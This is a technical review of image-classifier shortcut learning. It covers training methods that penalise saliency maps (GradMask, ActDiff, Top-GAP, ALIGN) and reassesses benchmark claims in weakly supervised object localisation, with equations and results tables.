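The edits must leave the object unchanged. When 5% of them replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the original label, the worst-group accuracy of the network trained on random backgrounds fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Nobody has a complete list of shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing the known ones can push a model towards others, and that the usual tests don't check whether the model now uses meaningful features. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a single token in a transformer may carry several shortcuts at once, which would make it hard to suppress one shortcut by masking or reweighting tokens.

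A test can also miss shortcuts when they are redundant. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border or a tint. Randomising one shortcut at a time rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still determined it. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed predictions found none of the shortcuts, while one that measured changes in the score found all eight.

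## What happens when the saliency map is written into the training loss?

A saliency map can also enter the loss directly. Each training step computes the map for the current image and adds a penalty if the map highlights the wrong places. This approach assumes that the map shows what the network relies on, so correcting the map should correct the reliance and keep accuracy higher when a shortcut fails. In the main test of this assumption, on chest X-rays, some networks improved only in generalisation and others only in their maps.

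### Penalising saliency in places that people mark

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a mask $A$ for each training image, in which a person has marked irrelevant pixels with 1 and all others with 0. For one image of class $c$, their loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\hat y_c+\lambda_1\sum_d\Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

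Here $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $x_d$ is pixel $d$, and the $\theta_i$ are the network's weights. The first term is the ordinary loss and the last is the usual penalty on large weights. The middle term grows when small changes to the marked pixels would change the summed log-probabilities. Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients at relevant pixels, because even these should have small gradients when the image is far from the boundary between classes.

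One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network without convolutional layers reached 96% accuracy on ordinary test digits but only 55% on those with squares. Penalising gradients inside the squares restored the ordinary accuracy. In another test, on tiny artificial images, masks for 50 training images (0.2% of the total) were enough to make the network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included some of those images.

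Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, adapted the idea to medical scans with two classes, sick and healthy. With $x_{\mathrm{seg}}$ equal to 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere, their loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_c+\Big\|\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\odot(1-x_{\mathrm{seg}})\Big\|_2$$

where $\mathcal L_c$ is the ordinary loss and $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ are the two class scores before the softmax. They penalise the difference between the scores because a pixel that raises both equally does not affect the diagnosis.

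The two penalties also differ in how they depend on the model's confidence. Let $z$ be the difference between the two scores and $p$ the resulting probability of "sick". The gradient of $\log p+\log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x$, so with two classes the penalty from Ross and colleagues vanishes at $p=0.5$ and approaches full strength only as $p$ nears 0 or 1. The GradMask penalty does not depend on confidence in this way.

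Simpson and colleagues trained on only 64 or 128 images and measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a random sick patient's scan higher than a random healthy one's (0.5 is chance). GradMask raised the average AUC over 20 runs from 0.809 to 0.836 for liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for heart scans. For brain tumours, AUC fell from 0.826 to 0.798. The paper summarises its results as a gain of 1% to 4%, which omits this fall. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

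A third method, ActDiff, leaves the map alone and compares activations. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, run each image through the network twice, once whole and once with all the pixels outside the marked region shuffled at random. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_c+\lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\mathrm{masked}})-o(x)\big\|_2$$

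where $o$ is the output of a late layer. If the network ignored everything outside the region, the two outputs would be identical and the penalty would be zero.

### Penalties that need no human marks

Marking every image is slow, and several methods avoid it. The simplest sets $A$ to 1 everywhere, which penalises the gradient at all pixels and makes the output change more smoothly with the image. Ross and colleagues cite a 1992 finding that this can improve generalisation. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) proposes a penalty that uses integrated gradients to favour stable attributions. The resulting maps matched human perception better, but the penalty was still large when training stopped, which the paper suggests is a sign that the optimisation was not working well.

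Ross and colleagues also describe a way to get the marks from the network itself. They train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and then train a second network with a penalty on those pixels. Repeating this produces a series of networks. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the ordinary accuracy. In some cases later networks relied on the squares again, so a person still has to inspect the series and choose one.

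Saliency-guided training uses the map to decide which pixels should not matter. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, repeat these steps for every batch:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel.
2. Replace the $k$ pixels with the lowest gradients with random values, giving a new image $\tilde x$.
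3. Run the network on both images, and add a penalty if the predictions differ.

The loss is $\mathcal L_c+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$, where the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the class probabilities differ between the whole image $x$ and the altered image $\tilde x$. If the network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for $x$ but 0.6 and 0.4 for $\tilde x$, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)\approx0.23$.

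This is nearly the opposite of Saliency-Guided Dropout, which removes the activations that contribute most. Here the network learns to do without the pixels it already uses least, so training should make it rely on even fewer pixels. The maps did become sparser on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of birds. On the digits, accuracy also fell faster when Ismail and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels, whichever gradient-based map they used. They ran this test only on digits because black is a natural replacement for a missing pixel there. They aimed to improve the maps without losing accuracy, not to improve generalisation.

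Top-GAP limits how many positions can contribute to the score. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, have the network produce one map $X^c$ per class, for example with 56 × 56 cells, and average only the $k$ highest cells:

$$S^c=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde X^c_i,\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\hat y_c+\lambda\|X\|_1$$

where $\tilde X^c$ holds the cells in descending order. Ordinary pooling would average all 3,136. With $k=64$, only the top 2% count towards the score, while the second term of the loss pushes every cell towards zero.

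ALIGN, from Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, trains a second, much smaller network to draw the masks. This "masker" produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, and learns by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{mask}}=\Big(f_y(x\odot M)-f_y\big(x\odot(1-M)\big)-1\Big)^2+\lambda_1\|M\|_1+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\mathrm{smooth}}$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The first term is small when the classifier is confident given only the masked-in region and not given the rest. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, for example, the term is $(0.6-1)^2=0.16$. The other terms favour small masks without abrupt edges. The classifier then learns from the ordinary loss, a penalty on the mismatch between its Grad-CAM map and $M$, and a regulariser that blends pairs of images. The two networks take turns, after a warm-up in which only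 the classifier learns.

The masker's loss does not distinguish the object from a shortcut. If the classifier recognises cows by the grass, the mask that best preserves its confidence selects the grass, and the penalty would then keep the classifier's saliency map on the grass.

### Second derivatives and running time

The penalties from Ross and colleagues and from GradMask contain a gradient with respect to the image, so training has to differentiate that gradient again with respect to the weights. For example, in a network with one input and the output $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$, the input gradient is $w_1w_2$ where the unit is active. A squared penalty is then $(w_1w_2)^2$, and its derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $2w_1w_2^2$. In a deep network, the software has to store the whole gradient calculation and run backwards through it. The appendix to *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively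 Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) explains how to make one family of networks twice differentiable. The other methods avoid most of this extra computation and storage.

| Method | Human marks | Second derivatives | Other extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the Right Reasons, GradMask | yes | through the whole network | none |
| ActDiff | yes | none | second run on the masked image |
| Saliency-guided training | no | none, because the map only ranks pixels | gradient calculation and second run |
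| Top-GAP | no | none | extra layers for a finer output map |
| ALIGN | no | only through the last layers | second network and several more runs |

Saliency-guided training avoids second derivatives but still doubled the memory needed and lengthened each pass through CIFAR-10 from 24 to 75 seconds. It also needed slightly more passes, so the total training time rose from about 47 minutes to 155.

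### The red herring experiment

Viviano and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on GradMask, began with the common view that networks that generalise well also produce good saliency maps. They trained a ResNet-18 on three tasks, each with a planted shortcut, and ran each setting with ten random seeds.

- In the synthetic task, the network has to tell images with one cross from images with two. A small box in a bottom corner gives away the answer in training, and its position reverses in the test images.
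- In the site task, the network looks for an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients come from one collection, and in testing 90% come from the other.
- In the view task, it looks for pneumonia in X-rays taken either from the front or from the back. Again, 90% of the sick patients have one view in training and the other in testing.

In the site task, the marked region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where earlier researchers had seen networks rely on the shoulders. In the view task, it was the boxes that experts had drawn around signs of pneumonia. To calculate the localisation score, Viviano and colleagues selected the pixels with the highest saliency, taking as many as the region contains. They then divided the overlap between these pixels and the region by the total area the two covered. A large region gives a high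 score by chance. For example, if the circle covers half the image, randomly chosen pixels score about 0.33.

The study compared ordinary training with five alternatives: ActDiff, the two gradient penalties, training only on masked images, and an adversarial method in which a second network is trained to detect from the activations whether an image was masked. The table shows results on the reversed test sets, with localisation measured on input gradients.

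| Training | Site, AUC | Site, localisation | View, AUC | View, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the site task, training on masked images gave the highest AUC but did not improve localisation, except for a slight rise on integrated gradients (from 0.33 to 0.38). ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and localisation. In the view task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20, far below chance, to 0.68, but its maps overlapped slightly less with the experts' boxes. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC rose only to chance level. An AUC below 0.5 means that the shortcut is systematically misleading the network, so GradMask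 removed that error without making the network any good at finding pneumonia.

Without a planted correlation, training with masks mostly hurt performance or made no difference. In the view task, ordinary training scored 0.76 and no method beat it. ActDiff scored 0.60 and training on masked images scored 0.50. In the site task, GradMask raised localisation from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

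On the synthetic images, localisation and AUC did rise together across runs. With ordinary training, the network misclassified nearly every test image. With ActDiff or the adversarial method, it learned to count the crosses. The two gradient penalties stopped it from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. The exception to the pattern was the network trained on masked images, which generalised well and had never seen the box in training, yet its saliency map still highlighted the box in unmasked test images.

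### How much the penalties contributed

On both X-ray tasks with a planted correlation, Viviano and colleagues' tuning set the weight of the penalty from Ross and colleagues to 0.0001, the lowest value allowed. The penalty's poor performance on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger penalty would do.

A similar problem affects ActDiff's large gain in the view task. In an additional search over a wider range, Viviano and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.71 with a penalty weight of about $10^{-12}$. They suggest that even tiny penalty weights regularise strongly when the marked regions are small. But a penalty term that small can hardly affect the network's weight updates, so something else probably produced the gain. One candidate is the learning rate, which was several hundred times lower than in ordinary training.

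The choice of when to stop training may also have contributed to the rise in AUC. In the main experiment, the validation images had the same reversed correlation as the test images, so the researchers could pick an epoch at which the network did not yet depend on the shortcut. They also ran five seeds with validation images that shared the training correlation, as is usual in practice. ActDiff then scored 0.33 in the view task, with the same learning rate and a similar penalty weight. Ordinary training scored 0.37 in these runs instead of 0.20, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable. The main ActDiff result still shows that AUC can rise without better localisation, but it is poor evidence that the penalty caused the rise.

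In the site task, two methods helped even without a reversed validation set. Training on masked images raised AUC from 0.64 to 0.78, and GradMask raised it to 0.74. In the view task, every method stayed below chance. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty weight on data from a different source than the training images. When no such data exist, Ross and colleagues suggest increasing the weight until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equal. In their tests, setting the weight wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

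### Shortcuts inside the marked region

Viviano and colleagues list several limits of their study. The samples were small, the shifts were large, and both real tasks were medical. A convolutional network also uses the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned inside the marked region can respond to similar patterns outside it. That would explain why networks trained on masked images still highlighted the shoulders. Finally, masking cannot remove a shortcut inside the marked region.

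This last limit matters most for the view task. When view and disease were correlated, the average X-rays of sick and healthy patients differed strongly in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso. The signs of pneumonia are in the lungs, so a network could infer the view from the same pixels that the experts had marked. A penalty on saliency outside the boxes would improve the network's map but leave the shortcut available. The same kind of penalty worked much better in the synthetic task, where the box and the crosses never share pixels.

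The experiment is therefore evidence against using a saliency map to diagnose a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as a difference in equipment or exposure. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts confined to one part of the image, such as a watermark or a ruler. The person looking at the map may not know which kind is present. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises the same concern about shortcuts not identified in advance.

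### Flat at the training images, steep between them

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, identify a separate weakness of gradient penalties. A gradient describes the network only very close to one image. For example, the function $f(x)=x-\frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2\pi}$ has gradient $1-\cos2\pi x$, which is zero at every whole number. If all the training values of $x$ are whole numbers, a gradient penalty on $x$ is zero, yet the output rises by 1 from each whole number to the next. Heo and colleagues prove a related result for a simple regression model and conclude that the penalty works reliably only if something else forces the function to be very smooth, which can reduce accuracy.

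Their alternative is to change the marked pixels during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\mathcal L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $m$ marks the irrelevant pixels, and the second term uses the most harmful change of size up to $\kappa$. This method needs no second derivatives, but searching for the most harmful change takes a lot of computation.

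They tested both approaches on three tasks with a known shortcut. In the first, half of each image is a handwritten digit and the other half is a colour that reveals the label. In the second, the background of a leaf photograph predicts whether the leaf is diseased. In the third, coloured patches appear beside about half of the harmless skin lesions and none of the cancerous ones. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of images, averaged over three seeds.

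| Training | Digits, % | Leaves, % | Skin lesions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Harmful changes to marked pixels | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty helped in every task, and changing the pixels helped more. On the digits, combining the two did far better than either method alone. A network can reduce the gradient penalty by becoming less sensitive to the whole image. After training with the penalty, the gradient in the coloured half was tiny, but the gradient in the digit half was only about four times larger. With a related method that guards against all changes within a range, the digit's gradient was about 20 times larger than the colour's, although both gradients were much larger than with the penalty.

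Changing pixels during training works less well when many of them carry the shortcut. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that each predict the label exactly and one relevant feature with noise variance $1/K$. Adding random noise to the irrelevant features gives the relevant one a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, this weight falls from 0.91 with one irrelevant feature to 0.09 with a hundred, because the noise averages out across them.

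Removing the shortcut made the network worse at recognising cancerous skin lesions. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. With the combined method, accuracy on cancerous lesions fell only to 70.4%. A clinic might well prefer the original network, since missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

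### Studies that report better maps and better accuracy

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, trained a ResNet-50 on about 25,000 photographs in ten classes, with human outlines of the objects. Every fifth epoch, they computed a Grad-CAM map for each image and used it to choose which activations to keep, rather than adding a term to the loss. If the map's peak fell on the object, they kept only the activations where the map was positive; otherwise, they kept only those inside the human outline.

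The method hardly changed accuracy on new photographs from the same source (61.9% without it, 62.0% with it), but the peak of the saliency map fell on the object more often. On six other kinds of image, including paintings, sketches and computer graphics, accuracy rose by an average of 2.56% in relative terms, or only a little over one percentage point. Crowd workers preferred the new network's map in 67% of 1,321 comparisons, but these used images on which the automatic test had already favoured the new network, so the result is weak evidence about other images.

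These results fit the explanation based on where the shortcut lies. In everyday photographs, the misleading context is mostly beside the object, so an outline of the object can exclude it. However, the study compares only two ways of training. It shows that both generalisation and the saliency maps improved on average, but not that networks with better maps tend to generalise better.

ALIGN reports gains in both generalisation and saliency explanations without human marks. Hong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and two benchmarks: VLCS, which combines four photograph collections that share five classes, and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from four camera locations. To test generalisation, they trained on one VLCS collection and tested on the other three. The accuracies below average their figures over the three test collections. DRE is an earlier method with the same image-blending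 regulariser as ALIGN but no masker.

| Training collection | Ordinary, % | Saliency-guided training, % | Saliency-Guided Dropout, % | DRE, % | ALIGN, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| LabelMe | 71.2 | 73.9 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 77.2 |
| Caltech101 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| SUN09 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| Average | 64.6 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 64.2 | 65.9 |

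ALIGN was the best of the five methods in 8 of the 12 pairs of collections and worse than ordinary training in the other 4. On average it beat ordinary training by 1.3 points, and most of that gain came from training on LabelMe. Results for individual pairs ranged from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6, and the tables don't include the variation between runs. Saliency-Guided Dropout did worse than ordinary training in 10 of the 12 pairs, so its gains on ordinary test images did not carry over to these shifts.

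Hong and colleagues judge the maps by two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the salient region is removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only that region remains. A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. On test images from the training source, ALIGN beat ordinary training on accuracy and both map measures in five of the eight data sets. It beat DRE on all three in only two data sets, and this is the comparison that isolates the effect of the masker.

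These joint gains are compatible with the X-ray results because the studies judged maps by different standards. Viviano and colleagues compared maps with regions that people had marked. In ALIGN, the masker learns to find a region that keeps the classifier confident when the rest of the image would not. The two measures give high scores for nearly the same thing, so a classifier that relied on the background could score well on both.

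A further test suggests that the mask's content matters less than the method's rationale implies. Hong and colleagues replaced the learned masks with masks from a general-purpose segmentation model, and then with the brightness of each pixel. The table gives the average of their accuracy figures over the eight data sets.

| Target for the saliency map | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None (DRE) | 82.8 |
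| Masks from the segmentation model | 82.1 |
| Pixel brightness | 82.4 |
| Masks learned by ALIGN | 84.2 |

Both fixed targets gave slightly lower average accuracy than training without a target, although Hong and colleagues describe them as an improvement. Brightness, which has nothing to do with the class, did better than the segmentation masks in six of the eight data sets. The learned masks did best in all but two data sets, where training without a target did better. This may be because the learned masks mark more useful regions, as Hong and colleagues believe, or because they adapt to the classifier as it learns.

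Top-GAP also improved both generalisation and localisation, without a second network. ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy barely changed (69.8% before, 69.7% after), while its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 23.6% on sketches and from 51.3% to 53.5% on corrupted images. On bird photographs, the localisation score rose from 0.27 to 0.44. Part of this increase probably comes from the finer map, since Nieradzik and colleagues compared a 56 × 56 map with an enlarged 7 × 7 one. They also chose $k$ separately for each test to maximise the result, and changed the architecture, the pooling and the loss together. The gains are consistent across networks, but these comparisons do not show that limiting the number of positions caused them.

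### Matching maps to human attention

Other recent work returns to human guidance. *Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer classifiers away from shortcuts. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) start from an existing method that penalises the squared difference between the network's map for the correct class and a map of what people considered important. They argue that this leaves out the other class, even though a two-class network chooses whichever class scores higher. Training can also steer the map for the correct class to arbitrary places without reducing accuracy.

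One of their variants therefore subtracts the wrong-class map from the correct-class map and matches the difference to the human map. Another matches the correct-class map to the human map and the wrong-class map to the inverse of the human map. A third matches the wrong-class map to the inverse of the network's own correct-class map. They trained ten DenseNet-121 convolutional networks for each setting.

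| Penalty | Synthetic faces, AUC | Fake irises, AUC | Chest X-rays, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-class map only | 0.602 | 0.786 | 0.866 |
| Difference of maps | 0.651 | 0.770 | 0.857 |
| Both maps separately | 0.651 | 0.752 | 0.856 |
| Inverse of own map | 0.609 | 0.790 | 0.855 |

The face and iris tests use kinds of fakes that were absent from training, while the X-ray test images come from the same source as the training images. Two variants helped clearly on faces, though an AUC of 0.65 is still poor. The only gain on irises was 0.004, far smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.09. On X-rays, all three variants did slightly worse than the existing method. Because every network here learned from human maps, this comparison tests only which form of the penalty works better, not whether the maps themselves help.

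## Do the saliency maps cover the object better?

The largest direct test of whether hiding regions broadens a network's evidence also uses human outlines of objects. It comes from weakly supervised object localisation, which aims to locate objects without paying people to draw boxes on the training images. A classifier trains on class labels alone, and researchers then check whether its saliency map covers the whole object. An ordinary classifier's map often marks only the most distinctive part, such as a bird's head, so several teams hid regions during training to make the map spread over the rest. They reported large gains, but most of these disappeared when researchers tuned every method in the same way.

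### From map to box

The standard map for this task comes from class activation mapping, a simpler forerunner of Grad-CAM. It applies to networks that average each of the last feature maps and then take a weighted sum to get the class score. The order of these two steps doesn't matter, so the weighted sum can come first, at each position:

$$M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_kA^k_{ij},\qquad S^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij}$$

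Each cell then has its own score for class $c$, and the network's score is the average over all cells. The grid of cell scores, $M^c$, is the class activation map. For these networks, Grad-CAM gives the same map, scaled by a constant and with negative values removed.

The usual way to score such a map has four steps:

1. Scale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
2. Keep every pixel at or above a threshold $\tau$.
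3. Draw the tightest box around the largest connected area.
4. Divide the area that this box shares with the human-drawn box by the total area the two cover.

The overlap is the area shared by the human-drawn box and the map's box, divided by the total area they cover. An overlap of at least 0.5 usually counts as a hit. Suppose the human-drawn box around a bird measures 100 × 60 pixels and the map gives a 40 × 40 box around the bird's head. The smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one, so the overlap is 1,600/6,000, or 0.27, which is a miss. A lower saliency threshold might give a 90 × 60 box that extends 10 pixels beyond one end of the human-drawn box. The two boxes then share 4,800 pixels and cover 6,600 in total, so the overlap is 0.73, which is a hit.

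### The original claims

Adversarial complementary learning (2018) attaches two classification heads to the same feature maps. It finds the high-scoring region in the first head's class activation map and erases that region from the feature maps before they reach the second head, which has to learn from the rest. The attention-based dropout layer does something similar without a second head.

When Yun and colleagues proposed CutMix, they compared it with the published results of these two methods. The table shows their figures for VGG networks on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. An image counts only if the box is a hit and the predicted class is correct.

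| Training | Birds, % | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| Adversarial complementary learning | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Attention-based dropout layer | 52.4 | 44.9 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 43.5 |

The gains were 9 to 15 points on birds but only 1 to 3 on ImageNet. Yun and colleagues also quote a combined score of 45.2% for Hide-and-Seek on ImageNet, but it comes from GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, and they give no figure for ordinary training of that network. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, list hit rates that ignore the predicted class. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the rate rose from 58.7% with ordinary training to 60.6% with Hide-and-Seek. They also list a later figure of 63.0% for adversarial complementary learning.

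### The same tuning for every method

That paper is the journal version of *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), which argues that much of the reported progress was illusory. The papers on Hide-and-Seek, adversarial complementary learning and the attention-based dropout layer had all compared settings on the test images, so the test boxes helped to choose settings for methods that were supposed to learn from class labels alone. Thresholds also varied, with the original class activation maps using 0.2 and CutMix using 0.15.

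Choe and colleagues therefore divided each data set into training images with only class labels, a small tuning set with human-drawn boxes or outlines, and test images for the final score. The tuning set had 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for birds and 25 for OpenImages, a collection with outlines of objects in 100 classes. They tried 30 random settings of every method with each of three networks (VGG, Inception and ResNet-50) on each data set. All methods trained for the same number of epochs, and each used its own best threshold.

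The table shows Choe and colleagues' results for networks at the end of training, averaged over the three architectures. For ImageNet and birds, the score is the percentage of hits, averaged over required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For OpenImages, it measures how well the map ranks the object's pixels above the background.

| Training | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
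| Ordinary, with class activation mapping | 62.4 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 62.6 | 60.6 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| Attention-based dropout layer | 61.7 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial complementary learning | 61.2 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 59.2 |

No method beat ordinary training on average. The team included both inventors of the attention-based dropout layer and three of the six inventors of CutMix, so they had little reason to want this result.

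The exact ranking is less certain. In the conference paper's main comparison, which used each network's best epoch and a required overlap of 0.5, ordinary training scored 63.8, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.2 points higher and CutMix 0.1 points higher. Choe and colleagues later rejected selecting the best epoch, because localisation fluctuates early in training and the peak may be noise. Some of the networks selected this way also classified poorly, with accuracy on birds ranging from 26.8% to 74.5%. In the journal version, which uses outlines for birds too, ordinary training scored 64.5 and these four methods scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower.

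Results for single networks were mixed. On birds, Hide-and-Seek gained 1.7 points with ResNet-50 and lost 3.3 with Inception. Each figure comes from one selected run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The 30 trials also give a rough test of how the amount of hiding affects localisation. Localisation improved when Hide-and-Seek and the attention-based dropout layer hid regions less often, and when the two methods that target high-scoring regions erased smaller areas. If hiding regions made the maps cover objects better, some intermediate amount of hiding should have given better localisation than the smallest amount.

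### Broad maps and fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold favours broad maps even when they separate the object from the background no better than narrow ones. Suppose one network's map assigns values of 1 to a bird's head, 0.15 to its body and 0.05 to the background, while another's assigns 1, 0.5 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.2, the first map yields a box around the head and the second a box around the whole bird. But both maps rank the body above the background, and at 0.12 both yield a box around the whole bird.

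Choe and colleagues show this effect in a photograph of a duck. With ordinary training, the saliency map peaked on the duck's face. With Hide-and-Seek and adversarial complementary learning, it spread over the body, but the best achievable overlap hardly changed. So the maps may well have become broader, as the methods' inventors reported, without matching the object's location any better. The same doubt applies to the box hits for Saliency-Guided Dropout.

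Counting only images with the correct class is also a problem because it mixes classification with localisation. When Choe and colleagues retrained a VGG network on birds, the attention-based dropout layer raised the share of hits from 71.1% to 75.6%, but the share of images with both a hit and the correct class fell from 45.8% to 39.2%. They attribute this to their shorter training, which left the network with the layer worse at classifying. In other papers, better classification could have raised the combined score even if the maps did not improve.

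The journal version recommends Hide-and-Seek and adversarial complementary learning as regularisers for classification instead, because they raised average classification accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points. The evidence for this is weak, because both gains come entirely from VGG on birds. There, the ordinary network, which was chosen for its localisation, was only 50.1% accurate, compared with 75.9% for Hide-and-Seek and 71.8% for adversarial complementary learning. Across the other eight combinations of network and data set, both methods slightly lowered accuracy on average.

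### Birds as an exception

Two later studies changed the evaluation again and found gains on birds. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object to the first scoring step, which sets the lowest value of each map to 0. Suppose a map's background is 0, the bird reaches 0.4 and the lowest cell is −0.1. Scaling the map to run from 0 to 1 puts the background at 0.2. If the lowest cell is −0.4 instead, the background rises to 0.5, and a threshold of 0.3, which suits the first image, selects nearly all of the second. Kim and colleagues therefore subtract a percentile of the map rather than its minimum, so a single very low cell has little influence.

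Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object to the hand-drawn boxes. Anyone who has such boxes could train on them directly, and Choe and colleagues had also used the test boxes to find each method's best threshold. Murtaza and colleagues tune with automatic boxes instead:

1. A pretrained model proposes boxes for each tuning image.
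2. The procedure keeps the boxes that contain the peak of an ordinary classifier's class activation map.
3. If several remain, it takes the one in which the classifier is most confident.
4. These boxes determine both the settings and the threshold, which then stays fixed for the test images.

The threshold mattered more than the choice of network. Murtaza and colleagues selected an ordinary ResNet-50 by classification accuracy alone. It scored 67% on birds at the best threshold, but only about 30% when a standard algorithm set the threshold from each map. With boxes from a model trained to propose object regions, the score was 69%, compared with 70% with hand-drawn boxes.

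The next table shows the change in percentage points from ordinary training in each study. Kim and colleagues averaged their results over three networks and three required overlaps, while Murtaza and colleagues used ResNet-50 and a required overlap of 0.5.

| Training | Birds, Kim and colleagues | Birds, Murtaza and colleagues | ImageNet, Kim and colleagues | ImageNet, Murtaza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
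| Hide-and-Seek | +3.6 | +5.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| CutMix | +2.5 | not tested | −0.3 | not tested |
| Attention-based dropout layer | −0.4 | +6.9 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Adversarial complementary learning | −2.5 | +4.9 | −2.6 | −1.6 |

Kim and colleagues write that all the newer methods improve on ordinary training for birds, but with their own scaling only Hide-and-Seek and CutMix do. Murtaza and colleagues found gains for all three methods they tested, though their comparison may favour methods with more settings. They tried 180 combinations of the common settings with each of a method's own options, so ordinary training had the fewest chances to do well. Counting hits also exaggerates the improvement. When Murtaza and colleagues tuned with hand-drawn boxes, the three methods raised the share of hits on birds by 4 to 6 points, but average overlap by only about 2 to 3.

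Hide-and-Seek's gain on birds, which appears in both studies, is the most credible. Kim and colleagues suggest that features common to all birds don't help to tell the species apart, because every image in this data set contains a bird. The network therefore relies on small details, so a method that makes it use more of the bird can help more. ImageNet's classes differ much more. The largest gain there in the 2024 comparison came from a new architecture, a transformer with an extra token for locating the object, which scored 6 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50.

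### Does Mixup narrow the map?

Neither Yun and colleagues nor Harris and colleagues measured the breadth of the saliency maps. Yun and colleagues write that Mixup makes a network focus on small regions, whereas CutMix makes it use more of the object. Harris and colleagues' Grad-CAM totals on CIFAR-10 seem to show the reverse, as they were highest for Mixup and lowest for CutMix.

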